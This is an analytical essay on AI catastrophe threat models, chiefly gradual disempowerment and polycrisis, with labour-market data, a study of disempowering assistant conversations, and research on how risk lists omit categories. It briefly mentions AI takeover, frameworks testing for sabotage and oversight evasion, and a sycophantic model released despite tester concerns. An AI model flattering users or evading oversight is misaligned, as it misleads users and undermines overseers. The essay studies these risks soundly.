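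Bales's polycrisis threat model consists of three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of each harm alone, and the result will cause or amount to a catastrophe. Suppose a wave of cyberattacks would do 10 units of harm by itself and mass unemployment would do 20. If together they did 50, because a government struggling with unrest was slow to repair hospital computers, the interaction would account for the additional 20.

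Bales identifies four ways in which harms from AI could leave society less able to deal with other harms:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience, as Covid did in Britain.
- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and so have less reason to act.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what had gone wrong.

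A society weakened in these ways could end up under the control of a few people, companies or countries. It could also leave its main decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests or pursue crude targets such as economic output. This outcome is close to gradual disempowerment, and Bales cites Kulveit and colleagues in describing it. A weakened society could also succumb to a deliberate AI takeover that a healthier one would have stopped. Bales acknowledges that harms can offset each other, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, but he sets such cases aside because he wants to describe how things could go badly wrong.

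The next table compares the three mechanisms. The remedies in the last row are inferences from how each mechanism works.

| | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative hypothesis | Polycrisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people lose | Leverage over institutions | Protection against shocks | The capacity to handle several harms at once |
| Needs a final shock | No | Yes | No |
| Institutions at the end | Perhaps efficient, but indifferent to people | Collapsed | Captured by a few, run by AI or overthrown |
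| Likely remedy | Legal and political power that does not depend on being needed | Backup systems and fewer small harms | Spare capacity and fewer small harms |

Backup power stations would help in Kasirzadeh's scenario but not against gradual disempowerment, in which the power stays on and public services may even improve. A regulator that measured only how well services worked could see good results until citizens tried to change something and couldn't.

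### Would people notice and resist?

The most detailed criticism of these scenarios is that the people in them hardly react. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes the danger worse and treat the public as onlookers. He argues that the gradual scenarios include society but leave out conflict, one of the main ways societies change. He does not defend the sudden-takeover view.

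Jedlička points to a long record of workers resisting new technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to get rules on AI. He thinks that workers threatened by AI may organise more effectively than earlier ones because many of them are highly skilled professionals. Their reaction may not match AI's real effects, because people who wrongly blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management will be just as angry.

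Jedlička also doubts that the process would unfold the same way everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social insurance, China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. A global and permanent loss of influence would have to occur despite all of these systems.

"Social singularity" is his term for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development. He compares the effect of expectations to a bank run, in which customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. By contrast, if enough people believe a warning about disempowerment, they may prevent the disempowerment.

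The claim that these scenarios contain only harmful feedback is slightly overstated. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh mentions negative feedback that could hold back an escalating process until it crosses a threshold, but she leaves open how this would work. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate, and they propose ways to slow or prevent the process. Jedlička is still right that organised opposition has little effect on events in either scenario.

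His historical examples are less comforting than they seem. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. British workers later won better conditions through unions and the vote, but that was when factories could not run without them. Kulveit and colleagues predict that workers will lose that advantage. A screenwriters' strike, for example, would not work if studios no longer needed human scripts.

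The point about different countries is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that a country that protects human work will fall behind its competitors, just as a company would. But countries don't go bankrupt and disappear as companies do, and a rich one could accept slower growth for decades. The reply is strongest where the competition is military, because a government might fear defeat if it kept slower human decision-makers in its armed forces.

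Opinion polls support part of the objection. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view in an AP-NORC poll. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from September 2026, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they worry about jobs but are optimistic about scientific advances. Voters have therefore noticed the speed of AI and the danger to employment, but these are earlier and more visible steps than the loss of political influence.

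Workers could also act too late. In the invented country above, they have the most leverage while 60% of tax revenue still comes from wages, but at that stage they have suffered little harm. By the time the harm is obvious, threatening to strike gives them much less leverage. Voters worried about jobs might still act early enough, even if they have never heard of gradual disempowerment.

Owners and executives may not be a better safeguard, even though they have power and would not want AI to run the world either. An owner who stops automating while competitors continue loses business to them, and Bales's point about private hospitals suggests that owners would be among the last to feel the effects. At first they would gain influence as their employees lost it. If the process stopped there, a small group of people would be in charge. That could still be a catastrophe, but it would be extreme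 concentration of power rather than the disempowerment of humanity as a whole.

Jedlička still thinks some possible futures end in disempowerment, while others lead to regulation, revolt or war. A failed uprising could strengthen the system it was meant to overthrow, and events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His criticism therefore weakens the case for a smooth, uniform decline much more than the case that people could be disempowered.

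### Would well-aligned AI prevent it?

AI researchers call a system aligned if it faithfully pursues the goals of the people operating it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks that economic and political pressures could cause people to lose control of the future even if AI systems are aligned. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud put the probability that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%, a personal and very pessimistic estimate.

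Obedient AI systems could produce an outcome that none of their users wanted. Suppose 100 employers can each save $2 million a year by replacing their staff with AI. Each time one does, the dismissed workers spend less, and every one of the 100 employers loses $30,000 a year in sales. Whatever the others do, an employer is $1.97 million a year better off automating than not, so a perfectly loyal AI adviser would recommend it. But if all 100 automate, each saves $2 million and loses $3 million in sales, leaving it $1 million a year worse off than if none had.

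The commentary *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats alignment as only the first phase of the problem. In the next phase, people have to keep effective control while living alongside AI that is more capable than they are in essentially every field, by a growing margin. The alternative is to accept disempowerment and try to arrange a future that is good for people even though they don't control it. The commentary describes this as extremely difficult, especially if people lose control unintentionally.

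Defenders of the alignment objection have a good answer to the employer example. All 100 employers would benefit from a binding agreement not to automate, and capable AI advisers could point this out and help negotiate one. AI could similarly help voters understand a proposed law or detect lobbying. If AI makes cooperation much easier, it might strengthen the corrections that Kulveit and colleagues expect to fail.

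Whether that happens depends on whose goals the systems serve. An assistant that serves one employer has no instruction to protect that employer's competitors or dismissed workers. Systems designed to serve the public would need somebody to pay for them and somebody to decide what the public wants. Alignment in Duvenaud's narrow sense settles neither question, so the objection succeeds only under a much more demanding definition of alignment.

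### Has AI begun to displace workers?

The best-known measurements come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who used American records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of workers up to June 2026. They compared occupations highly exposed to AI with less exposed ones, and young workers with experienced ones. They found no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy.

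They did find a large gap among workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The 19% is a shortfall relative to those peers, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment in less exposed work grew by 10%, for example, a group of 100 exposed workers would have had to grow to 110 to keep pace, and a 19% shortfall would leave 89. The gap had widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

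What AI learns from may explain the pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace knowledge that people can write down, which forms the core of formal education, more easily than the tricks people pick up through experience. Young workers rely more on the first kind. In a summary of the 2025 version of the study, Wladawsky-Berger (2026) notes that entry-level employment fell where AI mostly automates work but not where it mostly helps people do their jobs.

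If that explanation is right, the protection that experience gives may not last. People gain experience by working, so employers who hire fewer beginners now will have fewer experienced people to choose from later. Employers might respond to that shortage by using more AI, or by raising starting salaries and training more beginners. The payroll data cannot yet show which they will do.

The gap may have other explanations. In their February 2026 note *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen considered whether higher interest rates could have caused it. They concluded that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately in exposed occupations. As limitations of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the patterns weaken when they control for education, that some of the divergence began before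 generative AI, and that the patterns are stronger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. They describe their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused.

### How often do people hand decisions to AI assistants?

People can lose influence to AI without losing their jobs, by leaving more of the decisions to an assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

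In their terminology, an AI assistant disempowers someone to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, or leads them to make value judgements or take actions that don't reflect their own values. Losing a skill does not in itself count as disempowerment. Somebody who relies on satellite navigation and has forgotten how to steer by the stars can still go where they want, but somebody who lets an assistant write to their partner may send a message they don't mean.

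Reading the conversations would have violated users' privacy, so the researchers had AI models read them instead. One model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each type of disempowerment, and software then summarised groups of similar conversations. Because a conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, most of the ratings concern the potential for disempowerment. The researchers recorded actual disempowerment only where there were signs of it, such as a user returning to express regret.

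Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which the assistant could seriously distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe delegation of personal decisions and actions was less common, but still occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some type of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

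The researchers analysed about 13,000 conversations rated moderate or severe for delegated actions. Most often, the assistant wrote something for the user to send or say, and the user appeared to adopt it unchanged. Personal relationships were the most common subject, followed by careers. Some users asked what to say after every reply from a romantic interest, through 50 or 100 exchanges. In 0.018% of all conversations, or around 270 of the 1.5 million, the researchers found signs that a user had acted against their own values. One group of users had sent messages that the assistant drafted or coached and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

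That figure is probably too low, because people who regret a message may never go back and tell the assistant. The ratings are also imprecise. The researchers report that the model's rating fell within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but the scale has only four levels, so a model could meet that standard while often confusing "mild" with "moderate". The users of one assistant may also differ from those of others.

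Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had given feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, particularly from around June 2025, although it stayed below 10%. They could not identify the cause. Users may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters, or the people who gave feedback may have changed. Complaints about simple mistakes may also have declined as the models made fewer of them, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

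User ratings bear more directly on the argument about competition. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. A company that trained its assistant to maximise approval might therefore unintentionally encourage people to delegate more. But ratings were well below average where users had visibly acted against their own values, so people did object when they recognised the harm.

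Training alone does not seem to prevent disempowering answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers and checked which answers a standard preference model favoured. Developers use preference models, which predict what people will like, to steer an assistant during training. Selecting the answers that the model rated highest did not much change the share that were disempowering.

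All of this concerns private individuals, but gradual disempowerment would require something similar in institutions, where the evidence is thinner. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. They also suggest that personal and institutional effects might connect because teams of people and AI will probably outcompete people working alone before AI replaces people entirely. If the people in those teams routinely approve whatever the AI drafts, important work could stop reflecting anybody's values even though humans still officially do it.

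### Which findings would appear even if the hypothesis were false?

Evidence supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Most findings so far would be unsurprising either way.

| Finding | If gradual disempowerment has begun | If the hypothesis is false |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer young people in exposed jobs | Expected | Also likely, from ordinary automation or a weak market for graduates |
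| No economy-wide job losses | Possible at an early stage | Expected |
| People let AI write personal messages | Expected | Also likely, since people have always asked friends for help |
| Users like answers that decide for them | Expected | Also likely, since a clear answer saves effort |
| Users give low ratings when they regret acting | Possible | Expected |
| Most of the public wants slower development | Possible | Expected if voters are going to correct course |

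Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 10% chance and thinks a gap in young people's employment would be 80% likely if the hypothesis were true and 60% likely if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, learning of the gap should raise their estimate only to about 13%. These figures are invented, but the increase would be small for any finding that ordinary automation explains almost as well.

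The absence of economy-wide job losses does not refute the hypothesis either, because its proponents expect the process to be gradual. But a hypothesis consistent with both falling and stable employment is hard to test, which is a real weakness at present. Its proponents should say which observations would count against it.

Bales describes two ways the demand for workers could recover. AI could make the economy more productive and so increase demand for the tasks it cannot do, or it could create new kinds of work, as computers created jobs in IT support. If young people's employment recovered in this way while AI continued to improve, the first part of the chain would look much weaker. If the employment gap instead spread to experienced workers, and no new occupations absorbed them, that part would look stronger.

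The claim that displacement could end in catastrophe depends on later steps about how governments respond to citizens, which neither the payroll records nor the Claude conversations cover. To test those steps, a researcher could compare regions or countries where wages had come to provide a smaller share of tax revenue, and check whether governments there had become less likely to do what most voters wanted. If they had not, even large job losses would be a problem of unemployment and inequality, which governments have some experience in handling.

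## Why do lists of dangers leave out whole categories, and what helps?

Researchers at Anthropic have measured how often its assistant disempowers users, yet the company's safety policy has no threshold for people's loss of bargaining power. Ignorance can't explain that omission, but the way people use lists may explain part of it. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people who work from a list of possible causes give too little weight to the causes it omits. This happens even when the list has an "other" category, and even among people who know the subject well.

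### The car that would not start

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a complex system might fail. They put the failure at the top of a diagram, draw the main groups of causes as branches below it, and divide each branch into specific faults. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) examined whether people notice when a large part of a tree is missing.

Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of college students saw the whole tree, and two other groups saw versions with three of the six main branches removed.

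The same three psychologists reprinted the instructions in a later paper, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Students had to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimate how many of the delays each branch caused. They read that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", so anyone who saw a pruned tree should have counted delays from the missing causes under "all other problems". The table gives the students' average answers.

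| Cause | Full tree | Without starting, ignition and mischief | Without battery, fuel and engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Consistent answer for "all other" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

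The branches missing from the first pruned version had accounted for 39 percentage points. Students moved only about 6 of those points to "all other problems" and gave the rest to the remaining branches, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

The psychologists repeated the study with 29 professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 16 who saw the first pruned tree gave "all other problems" 21.5%, while the answers of the 13 who saw the full tree implied it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the omitted problems' share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. With such small groups, though, the difference may be partly luck.

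The experiment shows that people's estimates depend on how the diagram is drawn. It doesn't show whose estimates were most accurate, because the "consistent" answers come from other participants, not from car repair records.

A follow-up study found that people who saw a pruned tree also thought cars failed to start less often overall. This effect matters more for safety work, because a team with an incomplete list of AI dangers could similarly underestimate the total danger as well as misjudge how it divides up.

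### Why people overlook the missing branches

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- Availability: people don't think of causes that they can't see on the page.
- Ambiguity: people are unsure where a cause belongs, so they count it under one of the named branches.
- Credibility: people trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

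They varied the credibility of the story behind the tree, and separately observed which causes people could think of and how people sorted causes into categories. They identified availability, or how easily a cause comes to mind, as a broad threat to estimates of likelihood. They also found that ambiguity made the estimates worse wherever the tree's designers could not eliminate it. They could not trace any of the underestimation to credibility.

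Ambiguous headings are a plausible problem for AI frameworks. The tests under "loss of control" check whether AI systems sabotage their developers or evade oversight. Gradual disempowerment can happen without either, but a reader could count it under that heading, since people do lose control in it, and assume that the company's framework covers it.

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) proposed instead that people start by giving every option on a list the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. On the full tree, each of the seven rows would start at 14%. On a pruned tree with four rows, each would start at 25%, which is far too low for an "other" row that needs to hold 47%. In five studies, Fox and Clemen found a consistent pull towards equal shares that the older explanations could not fully account for. It was weaker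 among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, who elicit such estimates professionally, also showed it.

The finding has held up reasonably well. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four studies from a 2003 paper, using 603 Americans. People in those studies read one of two descriptions of an event and estimated its probability. For example, "Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week" suggests two possibilities, yes or no, and a starting point of 1/2. "The hottest day of the week will be Sunday" describes the same event but suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of 1/7. Most of the effects on people's estimates appeared again, but they were weaker than in the original. The study that looked for an effect on choices did not replicate consistently. The replication tested the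 pull towards equal shares, not the fault tree itself, but it is a reason to expect smaller effects than the 1978 figures suggest.

### Dramatic deaths and quiet ones

Availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, also affects which dangers people list. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied it in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, using 41 causes of death. They showed 106 pairs of causes to 111 students and to 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a group they considered some of the best-informed citizens in town. For each pair, participants said which cause killed more Americans and how many times more.

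Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes as the more common cause of death. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, but students thought tornadoes killed more. Another group of students, who estimated the number of deaths from each cause, tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. They also made specific errors that this tendency could not explain, and those errors were much the same from group to group.

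To find out where the errors came from, the psychologists read 184 days of the local newspaper. Those issues never mentioned deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, yet the paper reported 9.6 times as many homicide deaths and gave them 15 times the space. Participants tended to overestimate the causes that appeared most often in the paper. Slovic and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't show that newspapers caused the errors, because editors may print what readers already consider important.

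Companies may track loss of control, even though it has no precedent, because people can easily imagine it. Slovic and colleagues mention that a vivid film such as *Jaws* can distort judgements of risk, and many people have seen a film about machines taking over. The loss of bargaining power is more like asthma, in that it would affect people one at a time and rarely produce a dramatic scene.

Availability gives little reason to expect people to forget job losses, since newspapers constantly write about AI and jobs, and polls show that Americans worry about unemployment. It better explains why people overlook the later steps, in which governments stop needing the people who have lost their jobs.

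Experience can narrow what people prepare for as well as what they fear. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they could lose, "seeing the future as a mirror of that past". This resembles the complaint that AI threat models anticipate familiar dangers and miss harms from other categories.

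But publicizing a danger can also lead people to overestimate it. In the 1970s, scientists publicly raised the remote possibility that genetic engineering could create dangerous organisms. The scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and some of the scientists soon regretted speaking out. If regulators put displacement on their lists, people will find it easier to imagine and will probably consider it more likely, regardless of the actual risk.

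### How naming a danger makes it seem likelier

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler put this effect into mathematical form in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. If A and B are competing descriptions, and s(A) and s(B) are the strength of the evidence a person sees for each, then the person's probability for A is:

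P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If the support is 3 for A and 1 for B, the person gives A a probability of 75% and B 25%. The theory becomes interesting when a description covers several possibilities. Suppose A stands for "an accident", A₁ for "a traffic accident" and A₂ for "any other accident". Together, A₁ and A₂ mean the same as A, but the theory allows them to have more support:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

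Naming the parts can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten. It can also draw their attention to possibilities they already knew about.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the effect in doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and "none of the above" received 50% on average. The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Those three and "none of the above" together received 69%, although they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. Gastroenteritis received 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

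Some of those doctors may have forgotten about appendicitis, but forgetting can't explain the team's next result. The team described a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack to 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv, and asked each physician to judge the probability of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these outcomes had to occur, so the averages should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. Every physician must have known that patients sometimes live for five years, yet they gave extra weight to whichever outcome the question named.

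That second result is more relevant to AI companies, whose staff have certainly heard of displacement. People can give a danger less weight because it isn't written down, even if they all know about it.

The next table applies the formula to an invented risk register. Officials assume that AI will cause one catastrophe in the next 30 years, and estimate which danger is most likely to be the main cause. The register starts with four named dangers and a row for "other". Then someone splits "other" into lost bargaining power (support 5), extreme concentration of power (4), failures of infrastructure run by AI (4) and anything else (3).

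| Danger | Support | Probability with "other" as one row | Probability with "other" spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 6 | 20% | 15% |
| Cyberattacks | 8 | 27% | 20% |
| Loss of control | 6 | 20% | 15% |
| Manipulation | 4 | 13% | 10% |
| Other | 6, then 16 | 20% | 40% |

If the officials divided a $100 million budget in proportion to these probabilities, spelling out the last row would double its share from $20 million to $40 million, even though they would have learned nothing new about the world.

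The higher figure is not necessarily more accurate. The Tel Aviv physicians overestimated all four outcomes compared with the published statistics, so naming a possibility can push an estimate too high. Anyone can also raise a category's estimate deliberately by splitting it into named parts. If a security agency split "cyberattacks" into attacks on hospitals, banks and power grids, and their combined support came to 14 instead of 8, cyberattacks would rise from 27% to 39% and an unexplained "other" row would fall to 17%.

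Support theory usefully describes how people judge probabilities, but its formula doesn't always fit. The formula implies that when there are only two possibilities, the probabilities people give them will add up to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues found almost exactly that when they asked one group of medical students about a patient's chance of surviving and another about the chance of dying. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found sums both above and below 100%, and proposed an extension of the theory to account for them.

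There is less evidence that any of this changes what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. The possible diagnoses they listed were either sinusitis alone or sinusitis and four more serious conditions. Of the students who read the short list, 20% would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one. This result makes an effect on decisions plausible, but not certain, because an attempt to replicate the study on choices failed.

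### Would a team of experts do better?

Knowledge of the subject helps, but only partly. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, another study of pruned lists of faults, found that people who knew more were more accurate and less biased than others but still didn't adjust fully for the missing categories. Fox and Clemen's results suggest the same.

People who work on AI risk also have less relevant experience to learn from than mechanics do. A mechanic sees many cars that won't start and usually finds out why, but nobody has comparable experience with AI catastrophes.

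Experts who have to go beyond their data can be badly overconfident. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

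All of these people answered alone, usually within minutes, whereas a safety team has months, a library and colleagues who can point out what someone forgot. If five people each have a 30% chance of thinking of a particular danger, and they think independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But if all five trained in computer security, they may overlook the same things, and the group could do little better than one person. In that case, adding a labour economist would help more than adding five more security engineers.

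How a team begins may also matter. If the chair hands round a draft list, everyone starts with the same omissions. The experiments suggest that members should write down the dangers they can think of before seeing anyone else's list, which takes almost no extra effort.

### What structured reviews find and miss

Engineers in some industries go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail, rather than relying on memory alone. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on system safety list the limits of this approach. The approach covers single failures and not combinations, it works best on mechanical parts, and it deals poorly with software, human operators and pressure from management. It can also produce thousands of pages of worksheets. The most serious limit here is that engineers must already know the ways a part can fail.

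Chemical engineers use a more imaginative method called a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team works through the plans of a plant and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. For a petrol tank, "more" and "level" would lead the team to ask what happens if the tank overflows. The method is meant to find departures from what the designers intended, so it would probably miss displacement harm, which happens without any such departure.

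We can't directly measure what share of all hazards a review finds, because nobody has the complete list. A partial solution is to borrow a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and count how many turn up in a second catch. If one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 50, and 25 are on both lists, then the second team found 62.5% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 62.5% of all hazards, there are 50 / 0.625 = 80 in total. The teams have found 65 between them, so about 15 are still missing. This works only if the teams search independently. If they have the same blind spot, their lists will overlap heavily and they will wrongly conclude that they have found nearly everything.

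Accidents show more directly what reviews have missed. In 2001, ammonium nitrate in a warehouse at a Toulouse fertiliser factory exploded and killed about 30 people. Safety planning there had concentrated on toxic gas releases. In 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, where planning had concentrated on fires. The vapour exploded with a force that surprised specialists, though nobody died. Safety researchers call accidents like these "atypical scenarios" because they fall outside what a normal analysis treats as the worst case.

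Both explosions had precedents. Fertiliser containing ammonium nitrate had destroyed much of the German town of Oppau in 1921, and vapour had exploded at other fuel depots before Buncefield. This information had not influenced the plans for these sites, but a systematic search of accidents elsewhere could have corrected that. Such a search would help less with a danger such as gradual disempowerment, which has only partial historical parallels.

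Slovic and colleagues collected six ways in which experts overlook or misjudge paths to disaster. Several involve connections between parts that engineers had examined separately. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, for example, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. Two of the others are closer to displacement:

- Experts are slow to detect effects that build up. People had long counted accidents to miners as a cost of coal power, but took much longer to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems.
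- Experts fail to anticipate how people will respond to a safety measure. Dams and levees made floods rarer, so more people built on the flood plain, and the average yearly loss rose above what it had been before.

The levees worked, but the losses grew because people changed their behaviour in response. Inspecting the levees would not have revealed that.

### Which remedies help?

Telling people about the problem does very little. Lichtenstein and colleagues explained to participants that uneven news coverage and vivid memories distort estimates of causes of death, and asked them to avoid these errors, but they couldn't. In a related experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, participants heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and overconfidence. Afterwards, when they gave odds of at least 50 to 1 that an answer was right, they were right only 83% of the time. If their odds had been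 accurate, they would have been right at least 98% of the time. A training session on bias is therefore unlikely to fix a risk register.

Spelling out the "other" row has the best experimental support. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, which AI developers could easily do. Many now have pages on how a novice might make a pathogen and perhaps a phrase about "societal impacts". A fairer comparison would include an equally detailed, step-by-step account of how workers lose leverage. This remedy changes the weight given to dangers that somebody has already thought of, but it doesn't find new ones.

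A premortem is a popular way to look for new kinds of failure. The leader asks everyone on a team to imagine that their project has failed and to write down why. This has a clear advantage over a fault tree because people begin without a list. But they still draw on their own memories, so they are likely to think of dramatic causes first. Counting the reasons is also a poor test of the method, since a team could produce twenty that are all versions of a cyberattack.

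The failure that the leader describes probably matters more than the exercise itself. A team that hears "our model has caused a disaster" will tend to imagine an attack or an accident. The leader could instead say that it is 2045, no AI system has ever disobeyed anyone, and most citizens can no longer influence their government. The team would then have to work out how displacement could have led to this outcome, because the scenario rules out the familiar routes.

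Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is more systematic. Engineers at MIT developed it because many accidents happen when every component works. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who controls what and how each controller learns what is happening. For each control action, such as applying a brake, they ask what would happen if the controller failed to take it, took it when it was unsafe, took it at the wrong time or stopped it too soon. Finally, they ask why each of these might happen.

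STPA could in principle find gradual disempowerment. An analyst could draw a diagram in which voters control a government through elections and through the taxes and labour it depends on, and then ask what happens when the government no longer needs their labour. But the analyst has to include voters. If the diagram contains only a company, its model and its users, STPA will produce better descriptions of dangers the company already tracks. The method guides the search within the diagram, and the people who decide what the diagram includes can still leave out a whole category.

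Horizon scanning, in which analysts regularly collect early signs of change from many sources, widens the search. Much of this work is already done for AI, since anyone can consult the hundreds of risks in the AI Risk Repository. However, scanners who rely on the news will miss what it leaves out, and nearly half of the causes of death in Lichtenstein and colleagues' study never appeared in the newspaper. Scanning also doesn't show which of several hundred risks deserve attention, and AI companies drop slow harms when they make that choice.

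AI developers mention open-ended testing more often than any other remedy, but they all scored close to zero for finding new risks in SaferAI's audit. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem with its sycophantic model, but the company released it anyway. Open-ended testing would therefore need a rule for handling a tester's worry that no existing test can confirm. Even with such a rule, testers can find only problems that show up in a conversation with a model, and would miss the effects of large numbers of employers using it.

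The remaining approach is to plan for consequences, so that overlooking a cause does less damage. A hospital with backup generators doesn't need to list every reason the power might fail. A health ministry that prepares for any severe respiratory disease is safer than one that prepares mainly for influenza, as Britain's did before Covid. Among AI developers, Meta comes closest to this approach with its outcome-based framework.

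A finance ministry could plan for a large fall in tax revenue from wages without deciding whether AI, an ageing population or a recession was the most likely cause. Some of its preparations, such as taxes that don't depend on wages, would be useful in all three cases. But if AI had displaced most workers, those taxes would also remove one of the government's remaining reasons to care whether people have jobs. Planners who listed lost revenue as a consequence but left out people's loss of influence over the government could replace the revenue in a way that weakened that influence further.

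## Have established companies missed rivals from outside their industry?

Managers have a much stronger reason than the students in the fault-tree experiment to notice what their list leaves out, because an overlooked rival can put them out of business. They also have years to look, and researchers can check afterwards what they knew. The companies most at risk are incumbents, established businesses that a newcomer could displace.

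### How managers decide who their rivals are

In *Managerial Identification of Competitors*, Clark and Montgomery (1999) pointed out that researchers had studied how to identify competitors objectively but knew little about how managers do it. Clark and Montgomery surveyed 37 business students with work experience and 20 managers on a training course, according to Faria and Wellington's *Participant Identification of Competitors in a Marketing Simulation Competition* (2002). Each participant listed all the "major competitors" of a company they had worked for and explained their choices.

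The managers named between six and seven competitors on average. The most common reason, which 60% gave, was the competitor's products. Eight of the ten most common reasons described the competitor itself, such as its prices, size or financial strength. The other two concerned the market: the area it covered and how customers saw the company. But a manager who named a company for its products may well have been thinking of what customers would buy instead. The survey recorded which competitors came to mind and did not test whether managers had missed a threat.

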